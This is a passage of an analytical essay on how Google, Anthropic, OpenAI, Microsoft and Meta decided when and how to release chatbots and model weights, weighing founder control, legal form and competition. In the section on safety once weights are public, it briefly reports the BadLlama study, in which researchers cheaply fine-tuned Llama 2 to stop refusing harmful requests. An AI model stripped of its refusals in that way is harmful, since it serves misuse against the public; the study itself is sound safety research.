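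Duty to shareholders and caution therefore both gave Google's managers reason to hold the chatbot back. The two researchers had much less to lose. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked them to stay but would not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found Character Technologies. There they worked on technology similar to what they had built at Google. In 2022, within about a year of leaving a large listed company for a small private one, they released chatbots that role-played as famous people.

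### The Claude that Anthropic did not release

Anthropic was about a year old when it trained its first Claude, and its founding team included people who had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. The earliest statement about the withheld model is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It had since begun to deploy Claude because, it said, the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models was now "smaller".

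Anthropic trained the model in the spring of 2022, and TIME magazine dates the decision to withhold it to that summer. Co-founder Ben Mann has described an internal version that ran in Slack, the workplace messaging service. These accounts are compatible, since Anthropic could easily have let its staff talk to the model while it spent the summer deciding whether to release it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, loosely calls the withheld model an early version of "Claude 1". The product of that name came out in March 2023, after most of another year in which Anthropic could have improved it, so it is uncertain how good the 2022 version was.

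Explanations of why Anthropic held Claude back have changed more than the dates given. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic mentioned the withheld model while discussing research that makes AI more capable. It said it generally didn't publish such research because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. Elsewhere in the essay, it warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, but it didn't cite a race as the reason for holding Claude back.

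Amodei explained why Anthropic had held its chatbot back on a February 2026 podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. He said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. Once another company had launched, Anthropic felt free to follow. He called the choice very expensive commercially and thought it had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

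The two explanations are compatible, since a lab that doesn't want to speed up progress has good reason not to show rivals something better than they have. But the later version is more dramatic and gives the company more credit. Amodei also said the decision was "well documented". Most of the documents are Anthropic's own, and the earliest came out more than three months after ChatGPT. Anthropic made no public statement in 2022 that it was holding back a chatbot, which is understandable because announcing it would have defeated the purpose.

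Two accounts come from outside Anthropic. People familiar with events at OpenAI told Reuters that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had reached Altman in mid-November 2022, so the project existed before ChatGPT launched. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, later recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. He came away believing that Anthropic planned to build the strongest models for research but release only second-best ones, to avoid fuelling a race. Gwern wrote this down afterwards, but the conversation took place before anyone knew how ChatGPT would do, so his account is the best support for the motive Amodei gave in 2026.

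Neither piece of evidence rules out more ordinary reasons for waiting. The young company may also have lacked the staff or computing power to serve the public, and a model trained in spring might not have been ready for public use by summer. Anthropic has since had a growing interest in being seen to have waited on principle. Singh reported in *Anthropic*, a profile written for the company's share listing in November 2026, that the founders had told investors they were prepared to make the decision to withhold Claude again. By then the story was part of how Anthropic presented itself to the market.

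The Long-Term Benefit Trust had no part in Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot. Anthropic had the idea for the Trust before it had the model. In a footnote to its 2023 description of the Trust, the company said it had written an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its 2021 investment documents. But the committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023. Anthropic created the special shares that give the trustees their votes only when it closed a later funding round, and the Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, has said that Anthropic established the Trust in 2023. Even in October of that year, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), the trustees would start with the power to elect one of five directors. All three were the company's outside lawyers for the arrangement, so they had no reason to understate the trustees'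 power.

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation in 2022. This status protected the founders if an investor complained that they were giving up a lead, but it did not require them to wait, and no trustees were in place to press them to do so. The decision to wait therefore depended on the founders, and would probably have been the same if the company had never planned a trust.

### What the delay achieved

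Amodei thinks the world "gained a few months", but an account Reuters published in June 2026 complicates this. As Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* relays it, some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant" in 2022, and co-founder John Schulman was separately building a chat interface. OpenAI considered launching a chat-based assistant with its next large model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Then the rumours about Anthropic reached OpenAI, and Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered having to "ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022.

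If this is right, Anthropic's unreleased model brought ChatGPT forward by three or four months. This doesn't contradict Amodei, because he and the people who spoke to Reuters are making different comparisons. Amodei compares what happened with a world in which Anthropic launched Claude in the summer and the race might have started three to six months earlier. The Reuters account implies a comparison with a world in which OpenAI never heard about Claude and might not have released a chatbot to the public until March. Withholding the model may therefore have delayed the race by about as much as building it brought the race forward.

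The evidence for the Reuters account is decent but not strong. Four anonymous people familiar with the matter described both Altman's order and the earlier plan for March, but Reuters did not say whether any of them had heard the order directly. Schulman did not respond to a request for comment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* carries the same story, so it is not a second source. Some AI safety researchers had suspected something similar as early as March 2023, when one of them put the chance that a Claude demonstration had inspired much of ChatGPT at about 30%. The suspicion is therefore older than the rivalry over share listings that Reuters was covering.

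The account also doesn't show that OpenAI copied Claude. OpenAI had its own models and at least two projects heading towards an assistant. Its staff had heard a rumour that a competing chatbot existed, but nobody has shown that they knew how well it worked. The rumour seems to have changed the launch date and perhaps how finished the product was, but it didn't give OpenAI the idea.

Withholding a product to slow a race doesn't necessarily keep it secret. Employees talk, and a rival that merely suspects a launch has a reason to launch first. Anthropic's defenders answer that OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT and should bear the responsibility for what followed. That is a fair answer about blame, but a lab that trains a powerful model and waits still has to consider what its competitors will do when they find out.

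Amodei's claim about how much Anthropic lost by waiting is plausible but impossible to measure. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application up to then, and Reuters estimated that Anthropic spent about three years catching up. But launching in the summer of 2022 would not have guaranteed Anthropic those users. Before ChatGPT, nobody had shown that there was so much public demand for a chatbot, and Anthropic probably made its decision without knowing how much it was giving up.

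### The dispute over staying behind the frontier

Gwern and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, both came away from Anthropic with the impression that it would let others go first. Moskovitz believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, the highest level of capability any lab had reached. For a while Anthropic's conduct matched this. It released the first Claude after ChatGPT, and Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4, except that it could take in unusually long documents.

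In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said pushed the frontier forward. Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise not to do this. They argued that Amodei had privately reassured investors and prospective employees, who gave money or years of work partly for that reason, and that the company owed them a public statement if it had changed its mind. Some critics conceded that Amodei might only have been unclear, but they considered even that serious, given how much money he was raising and how dangerous he believed the technology to be.

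Anthropic employees have mostly replied that there was no promise. Some said the idea reflected the company's working priorities at the time and had never been an explicit commitment. One who joined in 2023 had hardly heard of it before the Claude 3 release. When told that a colleague remembered such talk as widespread in 2022, this employee said people had certainly discussed timing releases carefully, but always as general thoughts about strategy.

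The March 2023 essay partly supports each side. It does not commit Anthropic to staying behind anyone, and it warns that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying outdated models. But it does give the gap between Claude and the public state of the art as the reason for the release's timing. Even that sentence is ambiguous, because it describes the gap as "smaller" rather than closed, and some readers at the time took it to mean that Claude was slightly ahead of anything the public could use.

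Most likely, Anthropic did have such a strategy in 2022, and Amodei described it to several people, who took it as a commitment when he may have meant a plan. The critics have no document in which Anthropic promised to stay behind. Anthropic does not seem to have announced that the strategy had ended, so people who had relied on it learned of the change from a product launch.

Nobody could enforce anything said in those conversations. The company's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and a board could decide in good faith that having the best model served that purpose. Anthropic did promise, in the same essay, to publish rules under which it would develop models beyond certain levels of capability only if they met safety standards. Such rules depend on how dangerous a model is and would allow Anthropic to be first, as long as it met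 them. They became the basis of its later release policy.

### Two companies that waited and one that launched

By November 2022, Alphabet, a listed company with ordinary duties to its shareholders, had refused for more than two years to release a chatbot. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, had held one back since the spring. OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT that month, was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors owed their loyalty to a mission of benefiting humanity. If a stronger legal duty to the public made labs more cautious, OpenAI should have launched last.

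OpenAI had also become less careful by its own earlier standard. In 2020 it required a review before a developer could launch a GPT-3 product, and it was most suspicious of tools that would write anything for anyone. ChatGPT was such a tool, and it was open to the public from its first day. By then OpenAI had trained its models to follow instructions and refuse some requests, which made them safer in some respects. OpenAI's legal form was the same in 2022 as in 2020, so it does not explain the looser standard. Competition is the best-supported explanation, if the four people who spoke to Reuters are right.

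A director could have believed that giving everyone access served the mission, and OpenAI's researchers had written that year about the harm of excluding people, so the launch does not prove that nonprofit control failed. In the Reuters account, however, Altman gives the order, his staff carry it out within about two weeks, and the nonprofit's board plays no part. At least one director, Helen Toner, had serious doubts about what the launch had set off, but she published them about a year later. She co-wrote a paper that contrasted the ChatGPT launch with Anthropic's restraint and connected the launch with "frantic corner-cutting" in the industry, and Altman was reportedly unhappy with her.

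The danger of the technology doesn't explain well why the three labs acted differently either. They had broadly similar technology and could foresee similar harms, such as false answers, abuse and mass-produced text. But each had something different to lose. Google had a search business to protect from a chatbot's mistakes. OpenAI had reason to fear that a smaller rival founded by its own former staff would launch first. Anthropic had the most to gain from launching and waited anyway, so of the three labs' decisions, its decision is the one best explained by its founders' beliefs rather than by commercial interest. But almost all the evidence for those beliefs comes from what the founders said later and what one outsider remembered of a conversation in October.

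Google became less cautious soon after ChatGPT succeeded. Within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on the technology it had held back, and said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

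## 2023: Google launches Bard over internal objections

At a Google staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company was missing an opportunity by not releasing its chatbot, LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the technology put Google's reputation at risk and that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", according to CNBC's account, which Entrepreneur relayed. On 21 March 2023, Google opened Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, to the public, although two of the company's reviewers had advised against it.

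### From "code red" to launch

Google's management declared a "code red" less than a month after ChatGPT came out. Chief executive Sundar Pichai redirected several teams to build AI products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023), and the company planned to unveil 20 of them in 2023. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes the company's whole agenda as changing within nine days.

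Pichai still had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a normally cautious group of executives who discussed the safety of Google's products. He gave that job to Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance and directed the Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* quotes a recording in which she summed up Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives said they would still maintain safety standards. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessments of possible harm, according to an earlier New York Times report relayed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

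On 6 February Pichai announced Bard in a blog post, *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023). He called it experimental, opened it to "trusted testers" and promised wider access within weeks. Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power, so it could serve more people. Microsoft presented its own search chatbot the next day, and on 8 February Google held a live-streamed presentation.

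Shortly before the presentation, a mistake came to light in Google's advertisement for Bard. The advertisement showed Bard answering a question about which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. One of its answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% during the day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value, as Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

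Coulter and Bensinger give two causes for the $100 billion loss in market value: the mistake, and an event that failed to impress investors who already feared that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Google had not told them how or when it would add Bard to its search engine. One analyst thought the company had been inattentive and then rushed. The loss can't be read simply as a penalty for launching too early, because the fear of Microsoft was a reason to hurry, and one day's share price can't show which cause mattered more. Google said the error highlighted the importance of rigorous testing, and it kept to its plan of a public launch within weeks.

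In March Google began admitting people in the United States and Britain to Bard from a waiting list. The launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), called Bard "an early experiment" and warned that it could state falsehoods confidently, giving the example of a houseplant whose scientific name Bard had got wrong. Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation and gave users a button for checking answers in Search. On 10 May it announced that Bard would open to everyone in more than 180 countries, Fortune (2023) reported.

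Google was still cautious in parts of this launch. ETCentric's *Google Takes Its Bard Search Bot Public, a Rival to ChatGPT* (2023) pointed out that Google admitted users in batches when anyone could already use Microsoft's chatbot. Google said it had limited the release because of its internal debates. It also held back its stronger models, and Pichai said soon after the launch that Google "clearly" had more capable ones, according to The Decoder. Saving computing power may explain that choice as well as caution does. The launch was still a large change from Google's earlier refusals.

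### The reviewers' objections and Google's replies

Much of what is known about the internal objections comes from Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. Google asked employees to test Bard shortly before the public launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another asked it how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee had written in an internal message group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, many of whom agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

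These comments mix complaints about safety, such as advice that could kill a diver, with complaints about quality, such as simple factual errors, which may only make a chatbot a bad product. Google had asked these people to look for faults, and Bloomberg gives no error rates, so we can't tell from the comments whether Bard was worse than ChatGPT. Some staff thought that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

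In March, during the formal review, two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they recommended blocking the launch because they thought Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

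Gennai disputed this. She told Bloomberg the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told The New York Times that she corrected inaccurate assumptions, and that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

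She does not deny in her replies that the reviewers opposed the launch, and her last point would explain why their recommendation disappeared. The accounts differ on whether she made the risks look smaller. Neither article reproduces the two versions of the document, and the same people may have spoken to both news organisations, so the second report is weaker confirmation than it seems. On either account, the reviewers could not stop the launch, but managers responsible for shipping products could.

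Google called Bard an "experiment." Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the shortcomings of products with that label. If Gennai is right, the label also took away the reviewers' say on whether to launch. That might be reasonable for a small trial, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot that Google was opening to the general public and would extend to most of the world's countries seven weeks later.

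There is also some evidence that Google lowered its standards before it reviewed Bard. The company scores products on several measures to decide whether they are ready. At a meeting in December, Gennai told her group that child safety would still need a score of 100%, but that "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might need only 80 or 85% instead of 99%. Bloomberg doesn't report Bard's score or whether Google formally adopted the lower figure. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children's features. Workers also said Google had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the new AI tools. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles.

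### Microsoft had less to lose

Microsoft, also a listed company whose directors have ordinary duties to shareholders, launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine about six weeks before Google launched Bard. It had received similar warnings. In 2022, about ten months before Bard's launch, Microsoft ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. People working on the product argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a system that sometimes made things up.

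The New York Times also obtained an email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, sent in March 2023. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later, since the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run and is sometimes only weeks ahead. Microsoft had already launched by then, so the email is better evidence of the mood inside the company than of the reasons for its decision. That month Microsoft also laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team, after moving most of the team to other groups in October. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that six years of preparation had allowed Microsoft to move quickly and thoughtfully.

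Unlike Google, Microsoft didn't need a rival's launch to get started. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, decided in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Google had long dominated search, with Bing "a distant second" (Mollman, 2023). An unreliable chatbot could therefore harm only a small search business at Microsoft, and it might win users from Google's very large one. Microsoft went first despite its earlier embarrassment over Tay.

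### Why a rival's launch changes the best time to release

A company that already has a very profitable product gains less from launching a competing one, because some of the new sales replace old ones. Economists call this the replacement effect. Google's old sales were search advertising, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves fewer chances to show advertisements beside a list of links. Android Authority, summarising an early report on the "code red", noted that Google's own chatbot could reduce its advertising revenue in this way.

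Mistakes also hurt an established company more because they can damage trust in its other products. Gizmodo reported that Pichai and Dean made this point to staff in December 2022. While no rival has a comparable chatbot, the company can avoid all these problems by waiting, since its customers have nowhere better to go. Once a rival launches one, some customers may leave even if the company keeps waiting. It then has to weigh the damage its own chatbot might do to its existing business against the damage the rival's chatbot is already doing.

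A small example shows how this can reverse a decision. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Google. Suppose a company expects its search business to earn 100 over the coming year, and it can either launch a chatbot now or spend the year fixing it. Launching now would bring in 1 in new revenue and lose 1 in advertising. It would also carry a 20% chance of a blunder that costs 10, an expected loss of 2. If a rival has already launched, the company expects to lose 6 of its search earnings by waiting, but only 2 if it launches too.

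| Illustrative payoff over one year | No rival has launched | A rival has launched |
|---|---|---|
| New revenue minus lost advertising, if the company launches now | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost of a blunder, if it launches now | −2 | −2 |
| Search business lost to the rival, if it launches now | 0 | −2 |
| Total if it launches now | −2 | −4 |
| Total if it waits | 0 | −6 |

The company does better by 2 if it waits before the rival launches, but better by 2 if it launches afterwards, even though its chatbot is exactly as likely to blunder as before. On these figures, any chance of a blunder is a reason to wait when there is no rival. Once a rival is in the market, the company does better to launch as long as that chance is below 40%, the point at which both choices lose 6.

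If a challenger's search business earns only 5 and the other costs shrink in proportion, it faces an expected cost of 0.1 from a blunder and loses 0.05 in advertising. With the same 1 of new revenue, it gains 0.85 by launching before anyone else. This roughly describes Microsoft's position in search, though it leaves out the harm that a bad chatbot might do to Microsoft's other products.

These sums include harm to users only when it costs the company something. If a diver dies after following a chatbot's advice and nobody traces the advice back to the company, the loss in the table is zero. Alphabet's directors had no legal duty to the public. Such a duty could change the result if it made directors count all the harm, including harm that costs the company nothing.

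Google's leaders have since described their hesitation in similar terms. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in December 2025 that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. He also said that Google had underinvested in the technology, so caution was only part of the reason it was late. Pichai said in autumn 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, Fortune (2025) reported. He added that the chatbot had not yet reached a level that people would have accepted from Google. If he is right, ChatGPT brought Bard's launch forward by only a few months. But he had an interest in suggesting that Google was nearly ready, and the company had been refusing to release a chatbot since 2020.

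### The same owners, a different decision

Legal form can't explain why Google withheld LaMDA but later launched Bard, because Alphabet's ownership did not change in between. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page still held most of the votes, the directors had the same duties, and Pichai was still in charge. Google had cited its 2018 AI Principles when it refused to release LaMDA, and Hsiao and Collins cited the same principles when they launched Bard.

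Competitive position explains the launch much better. Google hurried once ChatGPT threatened its search business, and its reported orders to speed up came within weeks of the chatbot's release. The model's danger explains it poorly, since the reviewers still considered Bard unsafe in March. Outside pressure doesn't explain it either, because it came after Bard had opened. More than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders then called for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI, Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, and President Biden said companies should make products safe before releasing them.

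Google's founders, Page and Brin, became more involved when Pichai brought them into several meetings about catching up with ChatGPT, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. There is no report that they used their votes or had to overrule anyone. Microsoft, which has no founder with a controlling vote, released its chatbot at about the same time, so founder control doesn't seem to have been necessary for a quick launch.

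Google's structure may still have made the reversal easy. Pichai could change the company's priorities in days, and the reviewers who objected to the launch were its employees. An outsider with the power to block a release might have delayed Bard, but Google never had one, so its history can't show whether that would have happened.

This is also only one decision, and factors other than ownership may have influenced it. By early 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and people who had already seen a chatbot make things up may have been readier to forgive another one. Google had also pushed out Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, who had led its ethical AI team and were among its most prominent internal critics. But it withheld LaMDA for about two years after that, so their departure may have weakened resistance to Bard without causing the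 launch.

Google doesn't always release quickly when it falls behind. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) described the company as playing catch-up again, yet its Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Three engineers blamed a failure to prioritise coding abilities. This suggests that the model was not good enough to compete, which managers could not fix by accepting more risk.

Companies without a search engine to defend also faced pressure to release AI faster. In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Meta employees were circulating memos urging the company to speed up its approval of AI releases.

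## 2023 to 2025: Meta publishes the Llama weights under founder control

In January 2023, Meta's employees were asking for faster AI releases. Between February 2023 and April 2025, the company released four generations of Llama, a family of language models. It offered the first only to approved researchers, but starting with the second, in July 2023, almost anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, held a majority of the votes throughout, so the other shareholders could not outvote him.

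### Ten votes per share

Meta has two classes of shares. Class A shares, which trade on the stock exchange, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of the Class B shares, mostly through a trust and several holding companies. The table uses share counts for 1 April 2026 from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends shareholders before their annual meeting.

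| | Shares (millions) | Votes (millions) | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | 342.5 | 3,418.9 | 13.5% | 60.8% |
| Everyone else | 2,196.0 | 2,200.9 | 86.5% | 39.2% |

If every other shareholder voted against him, Zuckerberg would still win by about 1.2 billion votes. If one person holds all the ten-vote shares, and these make up a fraction *x* of the company's shares, that person has a majority when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, or when *x* is above one eleventh (about 9.1%). Zuckerberg could therefore keep control after selling nearly a third of his stake, with the sold shares converting to one vote each.

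The same majority lets Zuckerberg choose the directors who could overrule him on a release. The May 2026 election shows how much a director may depend on his support. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, kept his seat with 83% of the votes. But if Zuckerberg cast all his votes for Elkann, about 55% of the other votes went against Elkann, based on the vote counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

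### What outside shareholders asked for

Outside shareholders have tried for years to end this arrangement. A proposal for one vote per share failed in 2015, when Zuckerberg controlled 55% of the votes (Fortune, 2015). Another won 25.79% of the vote, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page by PRI, a network of responsible investors.

In 2026 the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management asked Meta's board to phase out the extra votes, ideally within seven years. It blamed the share structure for a series of oversight failures and cited October 2025, when investors' alarm over AI spending reduced the company's market value by $214 billion. The board replied that the structure lets management focus on the long term and that independent directors already protect other shareholders.

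The proposal won 26.5% of the votes cast for or against it. Meta does not publish results by share class, but *Meta AGM Results*, from the newsletter corpgov, estimated how other shareholders voted by assuming that Zuckerberg cast all his votes as the board recommended and subtracting them. The last column shows estimates made with that method for four of the ten shareholder proposals.

| Shareholder proposal, May 2026 | Support as counted | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
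|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85% |
| Annual vote on executives' pay | 27.1% | 87% |
| Report on the use of data for AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |

Zuckerberg's votes decided the first two results, but the last two proposals, both about AI, would have failed without his votes. None of the ten proposals concerned the publication of model weights. Glass Lewis, which advises institutional investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 7.6%, down from 21.4% two years earlier. These averages include the founders' votes, but they give no sign of growing demand for such proposals. Outside investors seem to want more say over Zuckerberg, and many worried about how much he was spending on AI, but there is little evidence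 that they wanted him to release models more cautiously and that he outvoted them.

### From approved researchers to open download

Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023, in sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. It said it wanted to prevent misuse, so this counts as a cautious release. Three months earlier, it had taken down the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism.

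The restriction lasted about a week before someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. VentureBeat pointed out that this leak, not Meta's release, first gave developers around the world full access to a model roughly as good as GPT. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks.

By then Meta's managers were arguing about how openly to release the next version. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who led the company's fundamental research group, wanted a wide open release. They thought outside developers would help the model improve faster and more cheaply. Opponents worried about the legal risk that somebody might use the model to commit crimes, and that it would be hard to start charging for something Meta had given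 away. Zuckerberg sided with LeCun and Pineau.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 for both research and commercial use. Confino (2023) reported that outside testers had tried to make the model misbehave before its release, and that Meta's usage policy prohibited using it for crime or warfare. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission to use Llama 2, and nobody was allowed to use it to improve a competing language model. Nathan Lambert of Hugging Face told Fortune (2023) that Meta seemed to want some control over who used the model and for what, but he still considered it far more open than other recent releases of comparable models.

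Meta trained versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, but delayed releasing the 34-billion version. In its technical paper, Meta said it had not had time to test that version thoroughly enough for harmful behaviour. Safety testing could evidently delay one model even after Zuckerberg had decided to publish the family. But the larger 70-billion version came out on schedule, so the delay did little to limit what people could do with Llama 2.

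On 23 July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, trained on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Zuckerberg called it the first open model at the frontier. Meta also relaxed the licence to let developers use Llama's output to improve other models. That change makes its earlier ban on doing so look more like a commercial precaution than a safety measure.

Llama 4 followed on 5 April 2025 and disappointed many developers. Meta had advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. But an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that ranking, and the downloadable version did much worse. Meta also described a far larger model, Behemoth, but postponed its release. The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve it enough, so the delay isn't evidence that Meta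 was being cautious about releasing it.

Disappointment with Llama led Zuckerberg to set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Digital Watch's *Meta pursues two AI paths with internal tension*. Executives discussed "de-investing" in Llama and using competitors' closed models, the New York Times reported, according to Quartz.

### The reasons Zuckerberg gave

Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day Llama 3.1 came out. Some of his reasons for releasing Llama openly concerned Meta's business, and others concerned everyone else's safety and freedom. Fortune (2024) noted that Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, partly because of its licence restrictions.

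Zuckerberg's business reasons for releasing the weights began with Meta's dependence on Apple. Meta reaches many of its users through iPhones, and he complained that Apple's fees and rules had kept the company from building things it wanted to. He did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI model in the same way. He also expected outside developers to build better tools around Llama. As a precedent, he cited Meta's data-centre designs, which other companies adopted as a standard after Meta published them. He said this had saved Meta billions of dollars.

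Giving the model away also cost Meta less than it would have cost a company like OpenAI, which sells access to its models. If OpenAI published the weights of its best models, customers could run them without paying OpenAI. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue. Free releases may even help Meta by lowering the price of AI models, which it needs and its rivals sell.

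Meta did not fully achieve the independence Zuckerberg wanted. *Mark Zuckerberg publicly praises Meta's Llama AI* (Hays, 2024) reported that Metamate, a coding tool for Meta's own staff, used OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside Llama. This suggests that Llama was not yet good enough to replace GPT-4 for everything Meta wanted to do. It doesn't refute the argument, because a company with a good model of its own can use a rival's when convenient and drop it if the terms get worse.

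Zuckerberg argued publicly that open models would stop a small number of companies from controlling the technology and would spread its benefits more evenly. Having copies of Llama gave users some independence, since Meta could not cut them off. But they had no say in whether there would be another version. Zuckerberg, who held 61% of Meta's votes, still controlled that decision.

The commercial and public reasons all favoured publication in July 2024, so the essay can't show which of them motivated Zuckerberg. The commercial reasons better explain why Meta differed from its rivals. If openness makes the world safer and spreads power, that is as much a reason for OpenAI to publish its weights as for Meta, whereas the commercial argument depends on a company not selling access to its models.

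### Safety once the weights are public

The main safety objection to publishing Llama's weights was that Meta would lose control of the model, as any developer does when it releases weights openly. Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 training a version of Llama 2 to stop refusing harmful requests, and reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that it kept its general abilities. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model to gather and process intelligence. Meta, which could not disable the copy, said that the use was unauthorised and that one outdated model hardly mattered to China's AI programme.

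Zuckerberg replied in the essay that he expected open models to cause fewer accidents because many more people could examine them. He thought large institutions could keep deliberate misuse by individuals and small groups in check as long as the institutions had newer models and more computing power. He doubted that closing American models would keep them from states such as China, which could steal the weights, and feared that it would mainly hurt universities and small companies.

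His argument about large institutions is strongest where defenders can tolerate missing some attacks. A social network with better models than the spammers can delete most spam, and the rest does limited damage. The argument is much weaker for threats such as biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic and a defender with more computers may still have no vaccine ready. Whether open weights are acceptable therefore depends heavily on whether the model helps with such attacks.

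Before publishing Llama 3.1, Meta tested whether the model would help people plan chemical or biological attacks. Volunteers planned fictitious attacks in six-hour exercises, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported no significant improvement from using the model. The result supports the release, but Meta ran the study itself, and an experiment with a limited number of volunteers can miss a modest effect. People can also find better ways to use a model after its release, when Meta can no longer add restrictions.

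Zuckerberg never claimed that every future model should be open. In 2023 he answered safety critics by pointing to the limited abilities of existing systems, and accepted that Meta would have to reconsider open release if AI reached superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI and plans to keep it that way*. He later argued that concentrated control of superintelligence was itself a danger. In response, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something so much smarter than people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Aguirre's objection is harder to answer with the 2024 essay's argument that large institutions can use better AI to keep small ones in check, because that works only if they can control the AI.

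### What founder control explains

Zuckerberg held a majority of Meta's votes both when the company restricted the first Llama and when it opened the second less than five months later, so his control can't explain why the policy changed. The danger of the models doesn't explain it either, since Llama 2 was more capable, though Meta had done more to make its chat versions safe. The senators had complained that Meta was too careless with the first model, so the outside pressure was for tighter restrictions.

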